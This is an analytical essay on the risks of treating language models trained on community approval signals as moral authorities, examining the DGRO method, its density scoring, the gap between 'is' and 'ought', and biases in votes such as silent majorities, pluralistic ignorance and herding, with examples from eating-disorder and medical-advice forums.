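# When a Model of Community Norms Is Treated as a Normative Authority: Risks, Safeguards and the Decision to Deploy

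## What a model of community norms is, and what makes it an authority

Some language models learn from what a particular community accepts, such as the replies its members upvote, the conduct they excuse, and the posts their moderators leave up. Developers can use such models to draft replies, sort posts for moderators, or predict how members would judge a case. The output describes a community's practice, but people can read it as a statement of what is right, and a platform can enforce it as one.

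Suppose a newcomer to a support forum for people with eating disorders writes that she is about to binge. The forum runs a model that drafts the kind of reply its members upvote, and the draft includes the line "Maybe pause, breathe, and check in with what you actually need right now." The scenario is hypothetical, but Gerard and Volkova (2026) print that line in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, among the sample outputs of a model they trained on the accepted posts of such communities.

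She reads the draft as what she ought to do. It may well be decent advice, but the model produced it because the wording is close to replies that members accepted in similar threads. The experts who rated the model's output judged only its relevance (whether a reply fitted the thread) and its authenticity (whether it sounded like the community). Nobody checked whether pausing and breathing helps a person in her position. If members had rewarded replies that praise fasting the next day, the same training would have made the drafts more likely to praise it too, quite possibly in the same warm tone. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms along with the rest.

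The term *norm model* covers any model trained to predict or reproduce what a given community accepts. The training data usually consist of acceptance signals, which are observed behaviours that developers read as approval, such as an upvote, a reply, a repost, or nobody removing the post. Some norm models predict verdicts. Delphi, a research system from 2021, returned judgments on everyday conduct that users described. Others score posts so that moderators can look first at the ones least like what the community usually leaves up. Others generate replies that resemble the community's own. These categories overlap. For example, Gerard and Volkova's method, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), scores candidate replies by their closeness to accepted ones and then uses the ranking to train a generator.

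### Common, approved, right

Much of the trouble comes from the word "norm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. This definition doesn't specify how many people follow the rules or whether the rules are good.

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of, but an experiment on littering showed that they can differ. The researchers left a handbill on the windscreens of 139 hospital visitors in a parking garage with no bins, and varied whether the floor was littered or clean. 41% of visitors dropped the handbill when the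 floor was littered, compared with 11% when it was clean. The gap was wider when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor (54% against 6%) than when he merely walked past (32% against 14%).

Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread in society, whether the garage floor was clean or littered. The experiment changed the evidence of what other people do and how noticeable that evidence was. On this account, people follow whichever norm they are attending to, and a norm model draws their attention to one. This gives a reason to expect some influence from a norm model, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how much, because a drafted reply on a screen is very different from a handbill on a garage floor.

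The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a person prefers to follow a social norm if she believes that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect her to conform (a normative expectation). These beliefs are distinct from her own view of what people should do, and the encyclopedia reports that behaviour is often affected by beliefs about others rather than by that personal view. Such beliefs can be wrong. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If forum members upvote what they think others approve of, they can go on rewarding a style of reply that most of them privately dislike, and a model that learns from upvotes will learn that style.

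Behaviour can also hide a norm. The same entry describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Someone who counted acts of sharing might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm was the reason they hunted alone.

An upvote doesn't fit neatly into either of the two kinds of norm, because it is something people do but developers read it as a sign of what people approve of. Gerard and Volkova warn against going further and treating acceptance as endorsement or consent.

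Neither kind of norm answers the newcomer's question about what she should do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* notes that the word "morality" can refer to what actually is good or bad, or to what people judge to be so. Cialdini and colleagues write that injunctive norms specify what ought to be done, which can mislead, because that "ought" expresses the view of the people under study. "Members of this forum think one ought to reply gently" is a descriptive claim, a statement of what people do or approve of, and a good survey could refute it. Without further argument, though, a survey of members could not settle the normative claim that one ought to reply gently.

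A community can widely approve of a bad rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives discriminatory norms against women and minorities as examples of harmful norms, and cites work on how the practices of duelling and honour killing become stable. In experiments, people have also kept inefficient norms in place by punishing one another for breaking them.

### The missing premise

David Hume gave the classic statement of the gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1738). He complained that every writer on morals he had read began with statements about what "is" or "is not", then switched without comment to what "ought" or "ought not" to be. He wrote that "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", so a writer who uses it must explain how it follows from statements of an entirely different kind.

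The newcomer's inference makes the same switch:

- Members of this forum upvote replies that advise a person about to binge to pause and breathe.
- So a person about to binge ought to pause and breathe.

The step needs the further premise that *this community's acceptance is a good standard for this question*. Hume's point means that someone has to state and defend this premise, not that it is false. The defence will differ by community and question.

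For some questions, accepting the premise carries almost no risk. Suppose a member wants to know whether to put a warning line above posts that mention body weight. What the forum accepts more or less settles the matter, just as local custom settles where the fork goes on the table. These are conventions, and a person's reason for following a convention is largely that other people follow it.

A contrasting case is a thread in Gerard and Volkova's data about whether the versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, that compounding pharmacies sell are safe. Upvotes could show which answer members like, but not where the raw ingredients came from, which worried one member. The binge case lies somewhere in between. People who have been through it know things that outsiders do not, and their upvotes may reflect some of that knowledge. That is an argument for the premise, but it needs evidence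 from outside the upvotes.

In the same chapter, Hume says that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find no matter of fact called vice until you look into your own breast and find a sentiment of disapproval. He means the sentiment that the judge feels on contemplating the action. A defender of the model might argue that if morality comes down to sentiment, a model of a community's sentiments resembles a model of morality. But the newcomer who simply follows the draft has not felt the sentiment Hume describes. She has a prediction based on other people's clicks. The demand for a reason stands whether or not one accepts Hume's theory of sentiment.

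Some experimental evidence also suggests that people treat the two kinds of question differently. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, describes the study in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Her team showed people a picture of an outfit, asking one group whether it had short sleeves and another whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less likely to say that the outfit broke the rule than to say that it had short sleeves, even though the rule mentioned only sleeves. A model trained on factual labels and then used to flag violations would therefore tend to flag more than people would, even if every label were accurate.

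### Reporting, advising, enforcing

A source has *normative authority* for someone when that person takes its verdict as a reason to act or judge without examining the grounds. This definition concerns how people treat the source, not whether it deserves that treatment. Such authority does not require a threat, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists "noncoercive authority" among the features of norms themselves. The observable part is *deference*, which occurs when a person changes her judgment or action because of the model's verdict.

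Deference is often sensible. People take a pharmacist's word about a dose because they assume that somebody examined the grounds for it and would have to answer for a mistake. Hadfield's fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya suggests that procedure matters too. Her team asked people whether they would help to enforce a ruling by Turkana elders that fined a goat thief three goats. When the story had the elders skip the required step of announcing the meeting in all villages, respondents no longer felt the same obligation to help, even though the fine was the same. (Her team was still analysing the data when she described this result.) A norm model has no comparable procedure unless somebody builds one around it.

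The justification a deployer needs depends on how it uses the output. Suppose the forum's model gives low scores to replies that mention calorie counts. The forum could *report* that members rarely upvote such replies, a descriptive claim that the voting records can confirm or refute. It could *advise* someone writing a reply to leave the numbers out, which requires the missing premise to hold. Or it could *enforce* the score by hiding the reply. The model then governs what the reply's author can say, even if she doesn't trust it or know that it exists. To enforce the score, the forum therefore needs both a good standard and some right to bind her to it.

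It is especially easy to slip from reporting into advising when a system generates replies. A system that predicts verdicts can begin its answer with "most members would say", so a reader who notices the phrase knows the answer is a report of members' likely views. That phrase has no natural place in a drafted reply, which addresses the newcomer directly and suggests that she do something. Unless the forum adds a label outside the text, she gets the advice without the report behind it.

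Gerard and Volkova present DGRO as a descriptive method and write that it should not be treated as a "normative authority". They say responsible use depends on transparency, community governance and domain-specific safeguards. At a minimum, they ask deployers to disclose how they use the community's data, let members send feedback and (where feasible) opt out, keep human oversight in high-stakes domains, and monitor for drift, meaning a growing gap between the norms the model learned and those the community now holds. In sensitive communities such as mental health forums, they also want deployers to consult stakeholders before deployment. Where governance, consent and redress are missing, they would use the method only for analysis. The paper does not test these safeguards. Its experiments measure how often the method picks out the reply that members preferred and how often judges prefer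 its drafts to those of other models, and none of them let members opt out, complain or overrule anything.

The list also omits a threshold for drift, who should be responsible for oversight, and who decides when an opt-out is feasible. The groups to which Gerard and Volkova offer DGRO may struggle to implement the list, because they lack institutional backing and cannot easily run a project to label preferences by hand. Monitoring, oversight and consultation also require people and standing procedures, so a forum with too few people to label its preferences may not have enough to supervise the model that replaces the labels.

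## Establish what the model measures

Before a forum decides how to use DGRO's drafts, somebody there should know how the method measures closeness to accepted replies and what that measure leaves out. It doesn't assess whether a draft is true or safe, although accepted replies may often be both.

### How DGRO scores a reply

The method starts with a pool of replies from the community, each stored with the conversation it answered. For the eating disorder forum, the pool would contain members' posts and the replies that drew upvotes or further comments.

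An *encoder* model then converts each conversation and each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, so texts with similar content have nearby coordinates. Gerard and Volkova use sentence-transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, which maps a sentence or paragraph to 768 numbers.

To score a new reply, DGRO first finds the 150 stored conversations nearest to the current one. This step matters because a reply that members like in a thread about recipes could be a terrible thing to write to someone who is about to binge. DGRO then measures the distance from the new reply to the replies people gave in those 150 conversations.

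A *kernel density estimate* turns these distances into a single score, the acceptance density. Each stored reply contributes an amount that is largest when the new reply lies right on top of it and fades as the distance grows. The score is the average contribution. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, the formula is:

score = (1/n) × Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here n is the number of stored replies, dᵢ is the distance from the new reply to the i-th stored one, and σ (the bandwidth) sets how quickly the contributions fade. A score near 1 means that the new reply almost coincides with the stored ones, and a score near 0 means that it is far from all of them. (A true probability density would include a further constant, but this has no effect on the ranking as long as σ stays the same.)

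DGRO ranks the candidate replies to a conversation by this score and forms preference pairs, each with two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. People normally choose the better reply, but DGRO uses the density instead, which also spares members from comparing painful posts.

### From pairs to a trained model

The last step is direct preference optimization (DPO). Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model favor replies with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs, with a simple loss function and no reinforcement learning.

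The trick, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains it, is that for any reward one can write down the best language model in terms of that reward and a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. Turning the equation around expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, so developers no longer need a separate reward model. For a pair in which reply A is marked as better than reply B, the loss is:

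loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives a reply, p₀ is the probability the reference model gives it, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start both models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If A's probability then doubles while B's halves, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Training therefore makes A more likely relative to B, across thousands of pairs.

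The densities determine which reply is A and which is B, but they do not appear in this formula. It therefore treats a pair with densities of 0.83 and 0.14 the same as a pair with densities of 0.0002 and 0.0001.

### A popular false claim

*Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* (2021) describes a forum where people who can't afford a dermatologist ask strangers for medical opinions. Volunteer dermatologists write some of the answers, but much of the advice from non-physicians promotes remedies without evidence. Other posters may wrongly reassure someone with a suspicious mole that it doesn't need an in-person exam.

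Suppose a forum like this has accepted four such reassurances in similar threads, and a norm model has to rank two drafts. One says the mole looks fine and there is no need to see anyone. The other recommends a referral because the border is irregular, and uses clinical language that members rarely use. The distances below are invented. With σ = 0.5, each accepted reply contributes exp(−2d²).

| Draft | Distances to the four accepted replies | Contributions | Score |
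|---|---|---|---|
| Common but false | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.92, 0.84, 0.73, 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Rare but correct | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.20, 0.14, 0.09, 0.14 | 0.14 |

The false draft scores about six times as high as the correct one. DGRO marks it as the better reply, and DPO makes the model more likely to write it.

Adjusting the bandwidth wouldn't correct the ranking. With σ at 1, the scores are 0.95 and 0.61, which are closer together but in the same order. Every distance in the top row is shorter than every distance in the bottom row, so any kernel that decreases with distance will rank the false draft first. Collecting more replies from the same forum wouldn't help either if most of them are more reassurances.

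DGRO measures how close a response is to what members accept, and it correctly scores the reassurance as closer. In a forum where members upvote the volunteer dermatologists, the same formula would favour the referral. The method would then pass on real expertise, which is the best case for using it. But the people running it can't tell from the density alone which of the two forums they have; they also need to know something about moles.

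### Opposite advice in similar words

The example assumed that the false draft and the correct draft lie far apart, but an encoder quite often places two sentences close together even when one denies the other. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about grant funding produced a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Negating the sentence produced a higher similarity, 0.98.

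Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses embeddings to detect when a rewrite changes the meaning of an instruction. The software caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

For embeddings of length 1, that similarity corresponds to a distance of 0.28. With the kernel from the mole example, an accepted reply at that distance from a draft would contribute 0.85 to the draft's score, compared with 1 if the draft were an exact copy. So if members of the eating disorder forum reliably tell people not to fast after a binge, a draft that tells the newcomer to fast could still score very well.

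How often this would happen with DGRO is unknown. Frias worked alone with small sets of sentences, and the software he audited used a different encoder from DGRO's default. Encoders also differ a lot. The best two of the nine encoder configurations he tested were fairly good at distinguishing reversals from faithful paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original (an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance).

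Gerard and Volkova tried two other encoders, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02. That test shows that several encoders predict votes about equally well, but it doesn't show whether adding a "not" to a reply changes any of their predictions. A forum could check this in an afternoon by taking fifty accepted replies, reversing the advice in each with as few changes as possible, and comparing the scores of the original and reversed versions.

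### How well density predicts votes

To test whether density tracks what members prefer, Gerard and Volkova needed communities whose preferences they already knew. They used the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the one labeled as preferred has the higher score despite appearing later. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so if a later one scores higher, readers probably liked it more.

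The researchers embedded all the replies in the training data, ignoring the labels, and scored held-out pairs of replies. They then counted how often the reply with the higher density was the one voters preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they also measured closeness to 1,000 random replies from the same subreddit, regardless of the question asked, and ran a supervised model trained on labelled preferences.

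| Subreddit | Density among random replies | Density among replies in similar threads | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

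Density among similar threads, the score DGRO uses, beat guessing in every test without using any labels. This suggests that much of what voters reward is visible in the replies themselves. The gain over guessing varied widely, however. In r/askhistorians, density gained 22 points and the supervised model gained 24. In r/askculinary, density gained only 7 points, while the supervised model gained 22. A forum that adopts DGRO without labels has no direct way to know which of these forums it resembles.

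In the r/askhr row, density among random replies reached 0.68 of an eventual 0.71. Most of what density picked up there was a general resemblance to other r/askhr replies, whatever the question. Gerard and Volkova describe density among random replies as near chance and say the signal comes from a reply's fit with its particular context. That is accurate for r/asksciencefiction, where the random replies were useless, but not for r/askhr.

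Accuracy rose with the strength of voter agreement, measured as the ratio between the two replies' scores. Across all seven subreddits the rank correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means accuracy always rises with agreement. Within single subreddits it ranged from 0.26 in r/asksocialscience to 0.90 in r/asksciencefiction. The paper reports five of these seven correlations as statistically significant, but by its own p-values only four are.

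Gerard and Volkova argue that this pattern counts against a fixed bias in the estimator, because a score that merely favoured certain replies regardless of context would not become more accurate as consensus grew.

This argument seems too strong. According to Stanford's notes on the dataset, strong preferences are generally easier to predict than weak ones. If voters simply liked longer replies, a rule that always picked the longer one would also do better on lopsided pairs, because luck plays a larger part in close votes. The correlation confirms that density is related to what voters prefer, but it can't show what the relationship is.

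The researchers then trained models on pairs ranked by density and tested them against real votes. These models achieved a substantial fraction of the accuracy of models trained on the votes. Most of the work used Pythia-2.8B, which is tiny by current standards, but using four other models with 2 to 8 billion parameters instead changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Typical, preferred and correct

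The pool of replies in the Reddit test included both those that voters preferred and those they liked less, so density in that pool measures how typical a reply is of replies to similar questions. The test showed that voters tend to prefer typical replies to unusual ones, but the name "acceptance density" overstates what is being measured.

Even the less popular replies in SHP had some approval, because the dataset includes a comment only if its score is at least 2, which takes at least one upvote. Gerard and Volkova write that rejected content falls in sparser regions of the embedding space. SHP can't be used to test that claim because it compares liked replies with better-liked ones and has no replies that voters pushed below zero.

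One possible reason typical replies get more votes is that members have learned what their community values and mostly write accordingly, so a reply becomes common because it is good by their standards. Another is that people like what is familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research finding that human preference data favours familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias. If familiarity drives the votes, voters will underrate a sound but unusual reply, and so will the model that learns from their votes.

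Style also affects a post's score. *The Language of Approval* (2025) estimated which features cause a post to score higher online, and these include clear writing, specific numbers, comparisons, light agreement and not hedging too heavily. A confident false claim can have all of these features, and an honest medical answer often has to hedge. The study also offers some support for norm models, because a model that learns from behaviour can pick up norms that posted rules leave out. It found that communities' rules cover civility and basic clarity but rarely mention the other features that members reward, so newcomers have to learn them by watching.

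Stanford's description of the dataset lists several limits. The preferred reply is "not necessarily the more factual one", and most comments cite no sources. The labels concern helpfulness, and Stanford advises against using them to reduce harm. Scores are also public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the preferred reply may not be the one people would choose if they voted independently.

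The choice of subreddits limits the evidence further. SHP covers 18 of them, including r/askdocs with about 7,200 pairs and r/legaladvice with about 23,000. Gerard and Volkova report results for seven, none of them about medicine or law. Their best result comes from r/askhistorians, where moderators are strict and expect answers to cite sources. Popular replies there have probably passed some check on accuracy before anyone votes on them, but a support forum may have no similar check.

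The pool omits silent members, and organised voting can distort it, but even a complete and undistorted record of what members like would not change the mole example.

### What the judges compared

Gerard and Volkova next trained models on communities without labelled pairs. These were eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and conflict-documenting groups on VKontakte, a Russian-language social network. The researchers inferred acceptance from upvotes, likes, reposts, replies, and how long a thread continued. Some of these signals are imprecise measures of acceptance, since a reply that starts a quarrel also keeps a thread going.

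Judges chose the better draft in each comparison because there were no votes to check against. Three language models did most of the judging, each answering three times with the drafts in random order. The judges preferred DGRO's drafts in 72% to 81% of comparisons with an unadapted model, and in 60% to 66% of comparisons with a model whose prompt included examples of community posts.

The most informative comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model simply learns to imitate the community's text. It uses the same data, so the difference shows what the density ranking adds. Here the margins are much smaller:

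- 57.6% on the specialised eating disorder forums
- 56.9% on Twitter
- 55.3% on VKontakte
- 53.8% on Reddit

The paper's text gives 58.8% for Reddit, but its results table gives 53.8%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The two figures can't both be right, because 58.8% lies outside that margin. If the table is correct, density ranking barely improved on plain imitation in the largest of the eating disorder datasets.

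To check the language models' judgments, three experts per community assessed 200 examples in total. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' judgments matched the expert majority's 78% of the time. Gerard and Volkova conclude that the models together are about as reliable as one more human annotator. That seems reasonable, but the standard is modest because the experts agreed only moderately. The experts also compared drafts with real replies from the community, while the table of win rates compares two models' drafts, so the check may not apply to those win rates.

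The judges may also favor typical writing. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, earlier work found that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. DGRO trains for typicality, so its drafts might benefit slightly. But text that is typical of an eating disorder forum may not be especially predictable to a general-purpose model, and nobody has measured the effect here.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked only about relevance and authenticity, and their definition of relevance includes fit with the community's norms. A draft that repeated a harmful norm in the forum's own voice could therefore win on both criteria, even though clinical experts helped to curate the data.

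### When every candidate is bad

The thread about semaglutide from compounding pharmacies shows a different kind of failure. One member argued that buying the drug this way was not necessarily unsafe. Another, who mentioned having taken the Hippocratic Oath, replied that nobody could guarantee its safety. During training, the system generated two candidate replies for the same thread. In one, the writer claimed to be a pharmacist and asked whether there was really a shortage. The other explained that keto is a low-carb diet in which the body burns fat for fuel.

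Neither reply is good, but the one about keto ranked higher. The pair therefore trained the model to rank an unprompted description of a restrictive diet above a question about the right drug, even though the community is for people with eating disorders.

Gerard and Volkova explain that all the candidates were far from anything the community had accepted in similar threads. At such distances the density estimates are mostly noise, so the ranking is effectively arbitrary. DPO receives only the order, so it treats this pair like any other. Gerard and Volkova present the case as typical of its kind but do not say how common such cases are.

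A developer could set a minimum density and discard any pair in which both candidates fall below it. This would probably have caught the keto reply, but not the false reassurance about the mole, which scored 0.83 and would pass any sensible minimum. Removing the noisy cases could therefore make the model more consistent without making it more correct.

### Learning rules that have no point

Even if all these problems were solved and a model learned a community's norms perfectly, its success would not be evidence that the norms were good. The experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this clearly because the rules its models had to learn were deliberately pointless.

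A newcomer model joined two others debating difficult exam questions. The established pair followed a hidden rule and shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed it too. Otherwise they answered "No response." The researchers wrote 48 such rules, including adding a dagger symbol, ending with a farewell, and writing "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer could learn the rule only by watching and joining the debates.

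Newcomers that followed the rule more often also answered more questions correctly, because following it gave them access to the other models' reasoning. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that writing "plok" itself helps with exams. Similarly, if people who write in a forum's house style get more help, this may be because members respond to those who fit in, whatever the merits of the style.

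The models were not very good at learning the rules, either. A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a component that edited its messages to fit the apparent rule helped, but unevenly. One version began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. A deployer who finds that a norm model does well on a few rules should therefore be slow to assume that it has learned the rest.

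The researchers also gave individual debaters quirks that no one enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the real rule, and those that followed the rule best tended to copy the most quirks. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The model's written description of the rule included the lightning bolt but also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

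Wynn and colleagues made the quirks harder to accommodate by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and introducing habits such as opening with a sonnet. The strongest model still copied them, and both its accuracy and its rule-following fell by more than half. Children in earlier studies, by contrast, copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside.

These models inferred rules from transcripts, whereas DGRO trains on density, so their failure rates don't apply to DGRO. But density has a similar weakness, because it rises with any feature that accepted replies share, whether or not members care about it. Suppose many upvoted replies on the eating disorder forum begin with the writer's own lowest weight. Members may upvote them for the kindness that follows and wish the number weren't there. Votes apply to whole replies, so drafts that include a number would still tend to score higher.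 The forum would have to ask members which part they meant to approve.

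## Check whose acceptance the model records

Asking members which part of a reply they meant to approve helps only if the forum asks the right members. The people who vote may differ from the people who read, and a vote may not reflect what the voter privately thinks. A model can therefore fit its data very well and still be wrong about what the community accepts.

### Who produces the signal

Suppose the eating disorder forum has 10,000 members. Only 100 of them vote, and 80% of those approve of replies that mention the writer's own weight. The other 9,900 read without voting, and 40% of them approve. The model records only the voters' approval, so its estimate is 80%. The true figure is (80 + 3,960) / 10,000, or 40.4%, so the model treats a style as popular when most members don't approve of it.

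Collecting votes for longer wouldn't help, because the extra votes would come from the same 100 people. Even if 1,000 members voted and each group's approval rate stayed the same, the true figure would be only 44%.

These numbers are invented, but very uneven participation is normal. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cite the rule of thumb that about 90% of users only read, 9% edit or vote, and 1% contribute new content. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. Its researchers traced conversations on X about mass deportations from the UK back to a handful of fringe accounts. Participation in a support forum may be less uneven than in political discussion on X, and the forum's own logs would be a better measure of it than any rule of thumb.

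Gerard and Volkova point out that members who have left, like silent readers, contribute nothing to the signal, although deployment can still affect them. On this forum, they could be the people whose views matter most. Someone who left because talk of weight made her worse is no longer there to downvote it, so her departure raises the measured approval of such talk.

Moderators also shape the record. If three moderators delete every reply that names a medication, the model will wrongly learn that members don't write such replies. Platform ranking has a similar effect. When Glenski and Weninger studied Reddit, it showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, and most comments in their sample never received a vote. A score of zero often means that few people saw the comment, so a developer shouldn't treat it as rejection.

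Some signals used to measure acceptance can rise as acceptance falls. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) ran a field experiment on Facebook that reached around one million US users. They randomly varied whether posts for a racial justice organisation had supportive comments, opposing comments or none. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. A developer who treated engagement as acceptance would have thought the posts were gaining acceptance while support for the cause was falling. This matters for DGRO because Gerard and Volkova used replies and thread continuation as the signal of acceptance on the specialised eating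 disorder forums.

To check for these failures, the forum can count how many different accounts voted for the accepted replies and compare that with how many people logged in over the same period. It should also calculate the share of votes that came from the busiest 1% of accounts. If that share is around half, the model largely records what those people accept. Moderators can add a sample of removed posts, with the reason for each removal, to show how much of the apparent consensus results from moderation.

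### What members privately think

Even a vote by every member could mislead because of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people who hold the majority view wrongly believe they are in the minority. For example, the landlords would all have rented to an unmarried couple but thought half their peers would refuse. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* gives another example, in which most Americans preferred multilateral foreign policies but many of them thought most others wanted the country to act alone.

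Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, apply the idea to machines that learn norms. They describe studies by Prentice and Miller of students who disliked binge drinking but joined in because they thought their friends were committed to it. They also cite O'Gorman's finding from the 1970s that white Americans overestimated other white people's support for strict racial segregation. In both cases, a model that learned from what people did or said in public would have recorded far more support for the norm than existed.

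The problem may be worse online. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline, which gives people false ideas of what others accept. Their paper draws together research from several fields, so it supports a general expectation but doesn't show how large the gap is in a particular forum. A small support group whose members know each other well might have almost no gap.

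Silence is especially weak evidence of acceptance. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* asked people in the UK and Arab Gulf countries about barriers to challenging posts that violate gender equality and social inclusion, including damage to relationships and the feeling that objecting is futile. It found misperceptions of what others think in both samples, though they took different forms. If members stay quiet because they misjudge how others would react, a developer who counts an unchallenged post as accepted will record their caution as approval.

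Once deployed, the forum's model can make the misperception worse. Coggins and Steinert warn that a machine that follows an unpopular norm serves as false evidence that the norm is popular. For example, a member who privately dislikes the habit of opening with one's lowest weight might see it in a draft that the forum describes as reflecting the community. If she concludes that she is unusual and keeps quiet, the next round of training data will lack her objection.

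Voting records can't reveal pluralistic ignorance, but an anonymous survey with two questions can:

- Do you like replies that open with the writer's lowest weight?
- What percentage of members do you think like them?

If 30% of members say yes to the first question and the average guess for the second is 70%, the votes reflect a mistaken belief about other members. The survey has to be anonymous, because a public poll would put people under the same pressure that distorted the votes.

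### Whether early votes steer later ones

Members may also vote for a reply because others already have. This *herding* is hard to detect in ordinary data because a comment that has many upvotes and goes on to get more may simply be good, as Taylor (2013) explains in a *Science* paper on social influence bias.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned the first vote on comments at an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, MIT News reports, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, giving each an upvote, a downvote or no vote when it appeared. The extra upvote made readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final rating by 25% on average. The downvote had no clear effect overall, because some readers followed it while others corrected it.

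Part of this was a change in how people judged. The researchers could track individual users, and Taylor writes that they found little evidence that the treatments drew in different kinds of voters. Instead, groups of users gave a larger proportion of upvotes to comments that already had one. The effect also varied by topic and by whether the earlier votes seemed to come from friends or enemies.

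Glenski and Weninger ran a similar test on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Their program voted after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the scores four days later.

| Random vote | News site comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +25% | +11.0% | No clear effect on the average |
| Downvote | No clear effect | −5.2% | −37.4% |

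In both experiments, one arbitrary vote could change the outcome, but the kind of vote that did so differed. The news site listed comments by recency, while Reddit ranked them by votes, so a single downvote on Reddit could push a comment out of view in a long thread. Glenski and Weninger think upvoted posts gained largely because more readers saw them. If so, readers needn't have changed their opinion of the posts.

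The result for Reddit comments calls for some caution. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, differences far too large to be due to chance. Either the assignment was uneven or some groups lost more comments than others. The finding that upvotes had no effect on comments also depends on the statistical test. Comparing average scores without the top 1% showed no effect, but rank-based tests on the full data detected a difference.

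*Good Question!* (2026), which reports an experiment with random upvotes on Stack Overflow, also describes earlier work on song downloads. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, small initial differences in quality grew into vast differences in downloads. Glenski and Weninger describe a follow-up in which researchers showed people a reversed popularity ranking, and the songs falsely shown as popular became popular over time.

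Herding isn't inevitable, however. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* varied the opinion of whoever opened the discussion of a paper at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and found no significant difference in acceptance rates. The reviewers had scored the papers before the discussion, which may be why the opener's view had no significant effect. Forum members usually see a reply's score before they have formed an opinion of it.

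For a norm model, herding matters most near the threshold between accepted and ignored replies. If the forum adds a reply to the pool once it has two upvotes, a single early vote can decide whether the reply gets in. After that, later votes that inflate its score from 200 to 250 affect DGRO less, because DGRO uses the reply's position and not the size of its score. Models that predict the score itself would learn the inflation too.

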